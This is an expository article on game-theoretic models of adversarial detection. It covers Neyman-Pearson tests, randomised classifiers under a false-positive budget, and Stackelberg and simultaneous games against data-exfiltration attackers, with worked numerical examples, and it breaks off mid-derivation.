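# Stackelberg games between a classifier and an evasive attacker under a false-positive limit

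## Detection errors, randomised classifiers and the order of moves

Adversarial detection is the task of finding attacks among harmless events when the attackers know something about the detector and can change their behaviour to avoid it. Examples include detecting fraudulent payments, filtering spam and finding intruders on a company's network. The defender has to decide in advance which events will raise an alarm, and too many false alarms make the system useless because people have to check them. Since the 1930s, statisticians have had a good method for detecting attacks that follow a fixed pattern. For attackers who adapt, researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. One of its models is the Stackelberg game, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market where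 one firm fixes its output first and a rival reacts. In the version for detection, the defender fixes a classifier (the rule that decides which events to flag) and the attacker studies it before choosing an attack.

*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) gives a concrete case. An intruder who has taken over a computer wants to send out a 100 MB file through Dropbox. The computer's regular user also has Dropbox, but uploads rarely and never uploads large files. A network monitor adds up the data sent out each hour and checks the total for anomalies. The intruder wants to finish quickly, but sending the whole file within an hour produces a conspicuous total. Sending it in small pieces is safer but slower. Because the monitor registers only the total, the intruder must also allow for the chance that the user uploads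 something in the same hour.

### Two kinds of error

An event *f* is whatever the monitor records in one hour. A randomised classifier *c* flags the event with probability *c*(*f*), and an ordinary classifier is the special case in which *c*(*f*) is always 0 or 1. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when the classifier flags an hour in which only the regular user was active, and a missed attack occurs when it fails to flag an hour in which the intruder was sending data. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that the classifier flags, and the detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags.

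Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, point out that a rule that always gives the same verdict eliminates one kind of error. A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false positives, and one that always does misses nothing. The difficulty is in trading one error off against the other. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared this to Laplace's old problem of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to acquit a guilty one depends on the consequences, and they left that judgment to whoever uses the test. Mathematics can show how to control one error and make the other as small as possible.

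Security defenders usually need to control false alarms above other errors. Harmless events far outnumber attacks, so even a low false-positive rate creates a lot of work. If a monitor reads 10,000 harmless hourly records a day and flags 1% of them, its operators have 100 harmless records to inspect each day. The defender therefore often works under a false-positive budget, φ, which is a hard upper limit on the false-positive rate. Other fields have similar limits. Brown (2011), in *ECE531 Lecture 2b*, a university lecture on detection, cites the US drug regulator's requirement that a new flu test have a false-positive rate of at most 10% and detect at least 75% of cases.

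Each false-positive budget limits the detection rate that any classifier can reach against a given kind of attack. Plotting the highest achievable rate against the budget gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the lower left, where the classifier flags no harmless events, and ends at the upper right, where it flags everything. It climbs faster when the attacks differ more from harmless activity.

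### The best test against a fixed attack

Suppose the defender knows how often each event occurs in harmless hours, *p*(*f*), and in hours with an attack, *q*(*f*). The defender then chooses *c* to maximise the detection rate, Σ *q*(*f*)*c*(*f*), while keeping the false-positive rate, Σ *p*(*f*)*c*(*f*), at or below φ. The Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the solution, which is to rank events by the likelihood ratio *q*(*f*)/*p*(*f*), a measure of how much more common an event is under attack than otherwise. The defender flags events in descending order of this ratio until the false-positive rate reaches φ. If flagging every event in the last group would exceed φ, the defender flags each of them with the probability that brings the rate to exactly φ.

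Brown explains the reasoning with a hiker who has $5 to spend on food and wants as many calories as possible. The hiker ranks the goods by calories per dollar and buys from the top of the list, though the last purchase may have to be a fraction of an item. In this analogy, false positives correspond to dollars and detections to calories. Any classifier that departs from the ranking uses part of its false-positive limit on events that yield fewer detections per false positive, so it would detect more by using that part on events higher in the list.

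A small example in Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, shows how much the fraction can matter. It has three possible observations, which one can read as three patterns of upload traffic:

| Pattern | Share of harmless hours | Share of attack hours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| B | 5% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| C | 15% | 99% | 6.6 |

Pattern C is the obvious one to flag, but it makes up 15% of harmless hours. Under a false-positive limit of 5%, a monitor that must flag a pattern always or never can flag only pattern B, which detects 0.2% of attacks. A monitor that flags pattern C one time in three also has a false-positive rate of 5%, but it detects 33% of attacks. The ROC curve of this example rises in a straight line to 99% detection at a false-positive rate of 15%, then is almost flat. The slope of each stretch is the likelihood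 ratio of the pattern that the monitor is adding.

Dudley remarks that scientists very rarely use randomised tests, because nobody wants the conclusion of an experiment to depend on an unrelated random number. So in ordinary statistics, randomising at the boundary mostly serves to simplify the theory. It has a second use against an attacker, since even one who knows the classifier perfectly cannot predict the next random draw.

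### An attacker who has studied the detector

The lemma requires a fixed *q*. Neyman and Pearson recognised that when there are several possible alternatives, the best test against one may not be the best against another. Suppose measurements follow a bell curve with a known spread, and the question is whether their mean has moved. If it can only have moved up, the best test flags high averages, whatever the size of the shift. If it may have moved in either direction, no single test is best against every alternative, because the best test for a fall flags low averages. In such cases, they wrote, "some further principle must be introduced".

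Their alternatives were facts of nature, however, and did not depend on the test. Yasodharan and Loiseau point out that this assumption fails in security. Designers of classifiers traditionally take the data to be independent of the classifier, but an attacker can learn the classifier and alter the data on purpose. In the example with three patterns, the monitor flags pattern C one time in three and never flags A or B. An intruder who finds this out and can shape the traffic switches to pattern A, and the detection rate drops from 33% to zero. The defender might respond by moving the budget to pattern A, but B and C would then be safe for the intruder. Recomputing the likelihood ratios after each change does not solve the problem, because *q* now depends on *c*.

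How far detection falls depends on how freely the attacker can change the data. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) models an attacker who intercepts messages and rewrites them, at a penalty that grows with the difference between the rewritten messages and the originals. The detector applies the Neyman-Pearson test as if the messages were unaltered. When the penalty is very high, the attacker leaves the messages alone and the test performs as it would with no attacker. As the penalty goes to zero, so does the detection rate. A detector that takes the rewriting into account does better, though still worse than one with no attacker to face. Petrova and colleagues used real records of DNS queries, the look-ups that turn internet names into addresses, through which an intruder can smuggle data out. They found that an informed attacker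 could send out data 50% faster against the best conventional anomaly detector than against a detector they had computed with the attacker's goals in mind.

### Equilibrium and commitment

Game theory adds the principle that an attack is a choice with a motive. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A randomised strategy, or mixed strategy, is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each chosen without seeing the other player's choice, such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

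In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first. The other, the follower, observes the commitment and best-responds. The leader anticipates this response when choosing a strategy, and the resulting outcome is the Stackelberg equilibrium. The order of moves matters only because it affects what the players know. If the follower cannot observe the leader's choice, the game is equivalent to one in which both players move at the same time.

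*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) works through a standard example in which a player can gain a good deal by committing. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the players move simultaneously, the row player does better with Up whatever the column player does (1 rather than 0 against Left, and 3 rather than 2 against Right). The column player can work this out and picks Left. Up and Left form the only Nash equilibrium, and each player gets 1.

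If the row player commits to Down first, the column player's best response is Right, and the row player gets 2. This gain depends on the row player being unable to reverse the choice. If the row player only announced Down, it would gain one unit by going back to Up afterwards, and the column player, expecting that, would stay with Left.

Committing to a randomised strategy is better still. Suppose the row player commits to Up with probability *x* and Down otherwise. The column player then expects *x* from Left and 1 − *x* from Right, and so chooses Right as long as *x* is below one half. The row player's expected payoff is then 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or 2 + *x*. This is 2.49 when *x* = 0.49, and it approaches 2.5 as *x* approaches one half. Conitzer stresses that the follower must see the probabilities but not the result of the draw. A row player who tossed a coin in public and then committed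 to the outcome could not expect more than 2. Likewise, randomising would not protect the network if the intruder could find out beforehand which hours the monitor would flag.

At *x* = ½ the column player is indifferent, so the model needs a tie-breaking rule. The leader gets 2.5 if the column player picks Right, but only ½ if the column player picks Left. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* calls the two conventions optimistic and pessimistic. Under the optimistic convention, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the outcome is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Under the pessimistic one, the follower breaks ties against the leader. The leader then has no best commitment in this game, because the payoff keeps rising as *x* approaches ½ from below but drops at ½ itself. Most work on security adopts the strong version. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk,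 Yin and colleagues, 2014) explains that assuming a helpful attacker serves only to make the optimum well defined. The leader can generally change the strategy very slightly, as from 0.5 to 0.499 here, so that the follower strictly prefers the action the leader wants.

Security models often make the defender the leader. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) attributes this to an assumption that attackers observe defences and react to them. In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016), the defender sets the threshold at which an intrusion detector raises an alarm, and the attacker can compute it. The roles are a modelling choice, however. Hu and colleagues, whose detector is unaware of any tampering, make the attacker the leader. Korzhyk and colleagues doubt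 that attackers always observe defences first, since surveillance takes resources and some defences, such as undercover officers, are hard to see. Simultaneous moves may better describe a game in which the attacker acts without observing the defence.

The order of moves loses its importance in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's equal loss. A cautious player in such a game can choose the maxmin strategy, which has the highest worst-case payoff. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, if both players can randomise over finitely many actions, the highest payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the other can limit that player. This payoff is the value of the game.

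Suppose that the intruder can produce any of the three traffic patterns, finds them equally useful, and cares only about avoiding detection. If the monitor flags every pattern with probability 5%, it meets the false-positive limit and detects 5% of attacks, whichever pattern the intruder picks. It cannot guarantee more, because the intruder can mix the patterns in the same proportions as harmless traffic, which makes the detection rate equal to the false-positive rate. Five per cent is far below the 33% expected from the Neyman-Pearson test, but the intruder cannot reduce it by learning how the classifier works.

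The uploader in a hurry is a harder case because large uploads are worth more than small ones. Researchers have modelled such situations in different ways. In the first, which Petrova and colleagues follow, the defender commits to a randomised classifier under a fixed false-positive limit, and the attacker observes it and picks the attack with the highest expected reward. In the second, that of Yasodharan and Loiseau, attacker and defender choose simultaneously, and the defender incurs a penalty for each false alarm instead of facing a fixed limit. The third is worst-case testing, a zero-sum game in which the attacker wants only to evade detection and the defender looks for the test that performs best against the least favourable attack.

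## The defender commits first under a fixed false-positive budget

Petrova and colleagues model the intruder's trade-off between sending the 100 MB file quickly and avoiding a conspicuous total. Every event is a list of measurements, such as the amount of data sent in an hour, treated as a point *f* in a feature space. Each measurement has known upper and lower bounds. Harmless events are random draws from a benign distribution *P*, which the defender can estimate from past records. An attack *f* earns the attacker a reward *R*(*f*) ≥ 0 if it goes undetected and nothing if the defender catches it. The defender chooses a randomised classifier *c*, which inspects an event *f* with probability *c*(*f*), and must keep its false-positive rate within the budget φ.

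An attack *f* goes undetected with probability 1 − *c*(*f*), so its expected payoff is (1 − *c*(*f*))*R*(*f*). The defender's problem is therefore:

minimise over *c* the maximum over *f* of (1 − *c*(*f*))*R*(*f*), subject to E_P[*c*(*f*)] ≤ φ.

The inner maximum, called the exploitability of *c*, is the payoff of an attacker who knows *c* and best-responds to it. The outer minimum selects the least exploitable classifier that the budget allows. Petrova and colleagues treat the game as zero-sum, so the inner maximum is also the defender's worst-case loss when using *c*. The selected classifier minimizes this loss, which makes it the defender's maxmin strategy. (The formula has a minimum on the outside because it counts the attacker's gains, not the defender's.) The same classifier is also the Stackelberg strategy, because an attacker who observes *c* will choose the attack that is worst for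 the defender.

This game doesn't need the general Stackelberg game's tie-breaking convention, because attacks that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. *Optimal strategies for detecting data exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers*, by Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, uses a forerunner of this model in which the defender may lose several times what the attacker gains. As long as that multiple is constant, the best choices on both sides stay the same. False alarms enter the model only through the constraint, so the defender gains nothing by staying below φ.

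### Three upload sizes

Suppose that a monitor distinguishes only three sizes of hourly upload, and that the false-positive budget is 5%.

| Upload | Share of harmless hours | Attacker's reward if undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 1 |
| Medium | 9% | 5 |
| Large | 1% | 10 |

Under the false-positive limit, a deterministic classifier can flag large uploads, which make up 1% of harmless hours, but not medium ones, which make up 9%. An attacker who knows this sends a medium upload and gets 5 with certainty. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, found the same weakness in fixed schedules for police patrols and air marshals. They call a deterministic policy a liability for the defender and a credible randomised one an advantage.

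How the defender randomises matters a good deal, however. Inspecting 5% of uploads of every size was optimal against an intruder who found all traffic patterns equally useful, but here it gives the attacker an expected payoff of 9.5 from a large upload. A more sensible plan is to inspect the rarest events first, as an ordinary anomaly detector does. Flagging every large upload uses one percentage point of the budget, and the other four points allow the monitor to inspect 4/9 (44%) of medium uploads. The attacker's best choice is then a medium upload, with an expected payoff of 5 × 5/9, or 2.78.

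That is slightly above the optimum. Once the monitor inspects 44% of medium uploads, the attacker has no interest in large ones, so the defender could inspect fewer large uploads without making them attractive. Using the saved budget on medium uploads would catch more of them.

### Deriving the optimal classifier

Assume for now that the defender sees the attacker's action as it is, so that a medium-sized attack appears in the records as a medium upload. Petrova and colleagues base their solution on Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, who analysed simultaneous play with a price on false alarms and found that the defender mixes thresholds on the attacker's reward. The first step is to pretend that the lowest achievable exploitability, *V*, is already known. A classifier that holds the attacker to *V* must do so for every possible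 attack:

(1 − *c*(*f*))*R*(*f*) ≤ *V*, and therefore *c*(*f*) ≥ 1 − *V*/*R*(*f*).

When *R*(*f*) is below *V*, the right-hand side is negative and the defender can leave the event alone. In all other cases the inequality gives the lowest inspection probability that will do. Any probability above this minimum can only add false alarms, so the defender can use the minimum everywhere:

*c*(*f*) = max{1 − *V*/*R*(*f*), 0}.

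Lowering *V* raises the inspection probabilities and therefore the false-positive rate, so the defender lowers *V* until the rate reaches φ. No classifier within the budget can hold the attacker to a smaller payoff, because it would have to inspect at least as often as the formula prescribes for that payoff, and inspecting that often would push the false-positive rate above φ.

In the example, suppose that *V* lies between 1 and 5. Small uploads then need no inspection, and the false-positive rate is

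0.09(1 − *V*/5) + 0.01(1 − *V*/10) = 0.10 − 0.019*V*.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *V* = 2.63. The monitor inspects 47% of medium uploads and 74% of large ones. To reduce the attacker's payoff to 2.5, it would have to inspect 50% and 75%, which would flag 5.25% of harmless hours.

| Classifier | Medium inspected | Large inspected | False-positive rate | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
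| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| Inspect 5% of every size | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% | 9.5 |
| Best deterministic classifier | 0 | 1 | 1% | 5 |
| Rarest events first | 0.44 | 1 | 5% | 2.78 |
| Optimal classifier | 0.47 | 0.74 | 5% | 2.63 |

Under the optimal classifier, a medium upload gets past the monitor 53% of the time and earns 5 when it does, while a large one gets past 26% of the time and earns 10. Each has an expected payoff of 2.63. With any number of attacks, an attack *f* that the defender inspects escapes with probability *V*/*R*(*f*) and earns *R*(*f*) if it escapes, so its expected payoff is *V*. The attacker is therefore indifferent among the inspected attacks, and the rest have expected payoffs of at most *V*. If one inspected attack had a higher expected payoff than another, the defender could lower the attacker's maximum expected payoff by moving some of the budget to it.

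Durkota and colleagues computed strategies from real uploads to Google Drive and found that, for one group of users, the attacker was indifferent among attacks ranging from 4 MB to 1 GB per time window. When they restricted the defender to fixed thresholds, the attacker's payoff had sharp peaks, and attackers could take out 24% to 42% more data, depending on their type.

The benign distribution affects the inspection probabilities only through *V*. Two events that are worth the same to the attacker get the same inspection probability, even if one is a hundred times rarer. An anomaly detector instead starts with the rarest events, and the gap between the two methods can be much wider than in the table. Suppose that 4% of harmless hours contain an odd kind of upload worth only 1 to the attacker, and that the share of small uploads falls to 86%. The anomaly detector now uses its whole budget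 on large and odd uploads, so the attacker sends a medium one and gets 5. The optimal classifier ignores the odd uploads because their reward is below *V*, and still limits the attacker's reward to 2.63.

A similar formula applies to patrols. Kiekintveld and colleagues study games in which a defender has too few patrols to cover every target, and the attacker's payoff depends on the target and on whether a patrol covers it. They derive the coverage that makes a target no more attractive than the others. If a caught attacker gets zero, this coverage is 1 − *V*/*R*, where *R* is the attacker's payoff from the target when it is uncovered and *V* is the expected payoff after coverage. Their algorithm covers the most valuable target until it is only as attractive as the second, then covers both until they match the third, and continues until the patrols run out.

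The same procedure works for the three uploads, with one difference. A patrol uses the same resources wherever it goes, whereas inspecting a type of event uses up the false-positive budget in proportion to how common that type is in harmless traffic. Inspecting large uploads with probability one half lowers their payoff from 10 to 5 and uses only half a percentage point of the budget. From there the defender has to lower the payoffs of medium and large uploads together, which uses 1.9 points per unit of reduction. The remaining 4.5 points lower both payoffs by 2.37, which again gives 2.63.

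### Searching for V

With three types of event, one can find *V* by hand. With continuous measurements there may be no convenient equation to solve, so Petrova and colleagues use bisection, a search that repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the answer. They start with the interval from zero to the largest reward. At zero, the formula has the defender inspect every event that has any value to the attacker, which normally exceeds the budget. At the largest reward, the defender inspects nothing.

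Each step tries the midpoint. If the resulting classifier exceeds the false-positive budget, the trial value is too ambitious and becomes the new lower end. Otherwise it becomes the new upper end, and the search looks for something smaller. In the example, the first steps are:

| Trial value | False-positive rate | Next interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50% | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | 5.25% | 2.5 to 5 |
| 3.75 | 2.88% | 2.5 to 3.75 |
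| 3.125 | 4.06% | 2.5 to 3.125 |
| 2.813 | 4.66% | 2.5 to 2.813 |

After nine steps, the interval runs from 2.617 to 2.637. The search stops when it reaches a chosen precision and returns the classifier for the upper end, which is guaranteed to stay within the budget. Bisection works because the false-positive rate never rises as the trial value increases. Each step only requires averaging the formula over a set of harmless events, however many measurements each event has.

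This use of the data also gives some protection against overfitting (fitting a rule so closely to past records that it fails on new ones). Šilhavý (2019), in *Using Double Oracle Algorithm for Classification of Adversarial Actions*, solves a version of the same problem in which the program sets a separate inspection probability for each region of the feature space. Inspecting a region with no harmless records uses none of the false-positive budget, so the program always flags events there. As the regions shrink, the classifier ends up flagging everything except exact copies of past harmless events, and Šilhavý concludes that the result is unusable in practice. The closed form uses the harmless records to determine a single number, *V*, and treats an event that has never occurred before like any other event with the same reward.

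### A limit on average or for every draw

One can also describe the optimal classifier as a random choice among deterministic ones. For each upload, the monitor flags medium and large sizes with probability 0.47, only large sizes with probability 0.26, and nothing with probability 0.26. These rules have false-positive rates of 10%, 1% and 0%, and their weighted average is 5%. The first rule's rate is twice the 5% limit, but the defender can use it because the limit applies only to the average.

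Šilhavý distinguishes this from a stricter version in which every classifier the defender randomises over must respect the limit by itself. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts the strict version for sensors that guard corridors and other routes to valuable targets. The defender may randomise over complete sensor layouts, but in each layout the probability that at least one sensor raises a false alarm must stay below the limit. In the example with three upload sizes, a strict limit would rule out every classifier that flags medium uploads. The attacker would then get at least 5 against any mix of the remaining classifiers, so randomising would not improve on the best deterministic classifier.

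The appropriate version of the limit depends on how often the monitor makes a new draw. In a network with 10,000 harmless hourly records a day, a monitor that draws separately for each record will flag about 426 of the 900 medium uploads and 74 of the 100 large ones, and the total will rarely differ from 500 by more than a few dozen. If it instead draws once a day for the whole network, it will raise 1,000 false alarms on almost half of days and at most 100 on the others. A team that can handle at most 500 a day would then need the strict limit.

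### When the defender sees only a total

So far the monitor has recorded the attack directly, but in the Dropbox case it records only the total of the intruder's and the user's uploads. An insider may be able to replace the normal uploads with the stolen data, which Durkota and colleagues call a replacing attack. An outsider working without the user's knowledge usually cannot, so the stolen data are added to the normal traffic, which they call an additive attack. In Petrova and colleagues' notation, the attacker chooses *f*ₐ, the user independently produces *f*_b from the benign distribution, and the defender observes *f*ₐ + *f*_b. More generally, they allow any rule that turns an attack into a random observation.

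The attacker's chance of detection is now an average of *c* over all the totals that an attack might produce. This undermines the closed form in two ways. First, the defender can no longer infer the attacker's reward from the record, because the same total can come from a big attack during a quiet hour, a smaller attack on top of a user's upload, or the user alone. Second, the inspection probability of one total affects the chance of detecting several attacks, so the defender cannot set each probability separately.

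The three upload sizes can illustrate this with a simple rule for adding them. Suppose that a small upload does not change the size category of the other one, that two medium uploads make a large total, and that anything combined with a large upload is large. The user's activity then has the following effect:

| Attacker's upload | Small total | Medium total | Large total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 9% | 1% |
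| Medium | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Large | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the defender keeps the old classifier, a large upload still brings the attacker 2.63, but a medium one now brings only 2.5, because one time in ten it shows up as a large total and is more likely to be inspected. The attacker, previously indifferent, now prefers the large upload. The defender can hold both attacks to 2.5 within the budget by inspecting 47.2% of medium totals and 75% of large ones. The closed form would require a false-positive rate of 5.25% to do this, because it leaves out the medium attacks that are caught when they show up as large totals. The detector that flags the rarest events first also holds the attacker to 2.5 here, so it is as good as any other.

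In realistic cases, the defender has to solve for all the inspection probabilities together. Petrova and colleagues do this by using linear programming on a grid or by training a neural network.

Adding uploads to a user's normal traffic hurts the attacker in this example, and Durkota and colleagues found a much larger effect in real data. They used 12 weeks of Google Drive uploads by 5,864 users and set a false-positive limit of 1%. Against the best randomised defence, an insider who replaced the normal traffic could expect to take out 23.71 MB, with later uploads discounted. An insider who added to the normal traffic could expect only 3.56 MB, because that insider had to leave room for whatever the user might send.

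How much an attacker can upload undetected depends on how regular the user is. If a user uploads nearly the same amount in every period, the defender can set a fixed threshold at that amount, and almost any addition will exceed it. If the user is irregular, a fixed threshold has to be high to avoid false alarms, and Durkota and colleagues found that the defender does better by randomising over several thresholds.

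### Why the defender would move first

The main argument for this model is that an organisation usually trains and installs its detector before the attack it hopes to catch, and the detector stays in place while attackers look for a way round it. Šilhavý considers the defender the natural leader for this reason. Durkota and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They assume the attacker either knows the algorithm or can find out the defender's strategy by surveillance.

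Vorobeychik and Li (2014) proved in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from data, an attacker who sees enough of its decisions can efficiently reconstruct it to any desired precision. They tested this on spam filters trained on Enron emails. The learning method that produced the better filter was also better for copying it. Randomised classifiers, which choose among several rules at random, were harder to reconstruct, especially when the rules differed a lot from each other.

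The proof requires the attacker to observe many verdicts, however, and an intruder inside a company's network may not be able to. To learn that the monitor inspects 47% of medium uploads, the intruder would need dozens of trial uploads, and almost half of these would lead to an inspection. The assumption that the attacker knows the exact probabilities is therefore often pessimistic. This pessimism makes the result useful, because an attacker who knows less about the classifier, or who chooses badly, gets at most *V*. The defender does not have to estimate how common attacks are or which ones attackers prefer, whereas the Neyman-Pearson test requires the distribution of attacks.

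The fixed budget also has a practical basis, since the number of people who check alarms does not grow with the number of alarms. An organisation may find it easier to say how many alarms its staff can handle than to put a price on each false one. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) makes a related case for separating learning from operational decisions. Learning is used to infer what attackers prefer, and a separate randomised rule decides how to respond to each event within the operational limits. The organisation can then adjust the rule when its staff changes, without changing how it infers attackers' preferences.

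A weakness of the model is that it covers a single attack. In the example, the optimal classifier never inspects small uploads, because each brings the attacker only 1. Durkota and colleagues let the attacker continue until caught and discount each further period by 10%. With the same discount here, an intruder who can come back every hour would prefer small uploads, because a stream of them is worth 10, compared with 5 for medium uploads and about 3.4 for large ones. McCarthy (2016) describes malware that smuggles out small amounts of data over long periods, disguised as ordinary DNS queries. One such program played a part in the theft of 56 million payment card details from the retailer Home Depot. A defender who expects such attackers has to measure events over longer periods, or let the reward reflect what an attacker can gain before being caught.

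The guarantee also depends on the defender's estimate of the rewards. The classifier depends only on their ratios, so the defender must estimate how much more a large upload is worth than a medium one, but not what either is worth in money. Even the ratios can be hard to estimate. In their tests on DNS traffic, Petrova and colleagues had to approximate the reward by multiplying the total length of the queries by their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An error in the ratios directly affects the result. If a large upload in the example is worth 20 instead of 10, the attacker can expect 5.26 from it against the supposedly optimal classifier, which is more than the 5 available against a monitor that flags every large upload.

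## Simultaneous moves with a price on false alarms

If the attacker cannot find out how the classifier works, each side has to predict what the other will do. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) made an early attempt to model both sides' choices in *Adversarial Classification*. In their game, the spammer is penalized for every change to a message, and the filter's owner is penalized for blocking legitimate mail. They computed one round of best responses rather than a Nash equilibrium, partly because there are far too many possible classifiers to search and partly because an equilibrium assumes an opponent who plays optimally. The filter learned from unaltered mail, the spammer found the changes with the smallest total penalty that would get each message past it, and the filter then adjusted to those changes. They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, with a penalty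 ten times as high for blocking a legitimate message as for missing spam. A spammer who could add up to 20 words got all 481 messages past the original filter. The adjusted filter missed 93, about as many as the original filter had missed before the spammer made any changes.

When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's results kept alternating between two values. The spammer padded messages with innocent-looking words until the filter came to associate those words with spam. The spammer then dropped the words, which made them look innocent again, and soon went back to using them. In 2026, Lin and colleagues still study simultaneous play alongside commitment, but with a limit on false alarms. They give a minimal example of such a cycle, in which a defender has one perfect sensor and two routes to guard. The attacker prefers the route without the sensor, and the defender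 then wants to move the sensor there. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so an equilibrium has to involve randomising.

### A game with a cost of detection

Dritsoula and colleagues studied the equilibrium that Dalvi and colleagues had set aside. In their game, a user is an attacker with probability *a* and harmless otherwise. Harmless users produce an event *f* with probability *p*(*f*), regardless of the classifier. The attacker chooses *f* and the defender chooses the classifier, neither seeing the other's choice. Both know *p*, *a* and what each side can gain or lose. If the defender plays the equilibrium, an attacker who has never observed the classifier can therefore work out the probabilities with which the defender chooses among classifiers.

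If the defender flags *f* with probability *c*(*f*), the attacker's expected payoff is

*R*(*f*) − *d* × *c*(*f*),

where *R*(*f*) is the reward from the attack and *d* is the cost of being detected. The defender loses what the attacker gains and also pays a price *k* for each false alarm. There are (1 − *a*)/*a* harmless users for every attacker, so the defender's payoff per attack is

−*R*(*f*) + *d* × *c*(*f*) − λ × (false-positive rate), where λ = *k*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

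The game penalizes false alarms but sets no limit on the false-positive rate. If one user in five is an attacker, for example, λ is four times the penalty for a single false alarm.

In this game, unlike that of Petrova and colleagues, the attacker keeps the reward even when the defender detects the attack. Dritsoula and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of malicious apps. By the time an app store removes such an app, its owner has already made money from advertisements or collected users' personal data. The owner loses future income, and the store gains about as much because it can give the advertising space to legitimate apps. Fake news is similar, since its publisher has already collected the attention and advertising money by the time readers find out that it is false. They acknowledge that spam is different, because the spammer gets nothing from a message that the filter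 removes before anyone reads it.

They also assume that detection costs the attacker the same amount for every attack. That may well hold when the cost is lost future income, but a fine for tax fraud usually depends on the amount hidden. The assumption that the damage to the defender equals the attacker's reward isn't needed, because in this game the damage occurs whether or not the defender detects the attack, so its size doesn't affect which classifier is best.

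### Why thresholds on the reward are enough

A deterministic classifier either flags or doesn't flag each possible event, so there are 2ⁿ possible classifiers for *n* events. Three upload sizes give only eight classifiers, but twenty yes-or-no features can combine into about a million events, and the number of classifiers then has more than 300,000 digits. This growth deterred Dalvi and colleagues. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender loses nothing by considering only *n* + 1 of these classifiers.

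The proof starts from the fact that both payoffs depend on the classifier only through the detection probabilities *c*(*f*). Which of several rules raised the alarm doesn't matter to either side, so the defender only has to choose one probability for each event.

They then show that, in equilibrium, events with higher rewards have higher detection probabilities. The defender has no reason to inspect an event that attackers never use, because doing so only produces false alarms. Attackers must therefore use every event that the defender inspects. They will only use several events if all of them bring the same expected payoff, *G*, so for each of these events

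*R*(*f*) − *d* × *c*(*f*) = *G*, and therefore *c*(*f*) = (*R*(*f*) − *G*)/*d*.

The detection probability rises in a straight line with the reward, and the defender leaves events worth less than *G* alone. (This argument requires harmless users to produce every event at least occasionally. Dritsoula and colleagues deal separately with events that only attackers produce, which the defender can flag at no cost, and reach the same conclusion.)

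The last step is to produce these probabilities with simple rules. A threshold classifier flags every event whose reward to the attacker is at least *t*. If the defender draws *t* at random, an event with a higher reward meets more of the possible thresholds and is more likely to be flagged. The defender can match any set of detection probabilities that rise with the reward by choosing how often to use each threshold. Each threshold except the lowest in use gets a probability equal to the gap between its reward and the next lower reward, divided by *d*. The defender needs at most *n* + 1 thresholds, one for each different reward and one above them all that flags nothing. The optimal classifier for the three upload sizes is also a random mix of thresholds.

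This result matters for detectors that use several measurements. Standard methods such as logistic regression separate attacks from harmless events with a boundary of a fixed shape, typically a straight line, and training only determines where that boundary lies. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that such a detector is bound to be suboptimal if the attacker's reward doesn't follow the same shape. The defender should combine the measurements in the same way as the attacker's reward function.

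A threshold classifier also simplifies the attacker's problem. It treats all attack sequences with the same reward alike, so the analysis can group them. Suppose an intruder can attack one of three servers, or none, in each of ten periods. There are about a million possible sequences, but if the reward depends only on the number of attacks on each server, there are at most 286 different rewards.

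### Why the attacker imitates harmless users

In a mixed equilibrium, each player randomises to make the opponent indifferent (Loiseau, 2016, *Network Economics*, lecture slides). The attacker's probabilities therefore depend on the defender's payoffs, and vice versa.

Suppose that the attacker chooses *f* with probability *q*(*f*). Flagging *f* brings the defender *d* × *q*(*f*) from detected attacks and costs λ × *p*(*f*) in false alarms. If the benefit is greater than the cost, the defender should always flag *f*, and if it is smaller, never. A defender who flags *f* only some of the time must find the two equal, which gives

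*q*(*f*) = (λ/*d*) × *p*(*f*).

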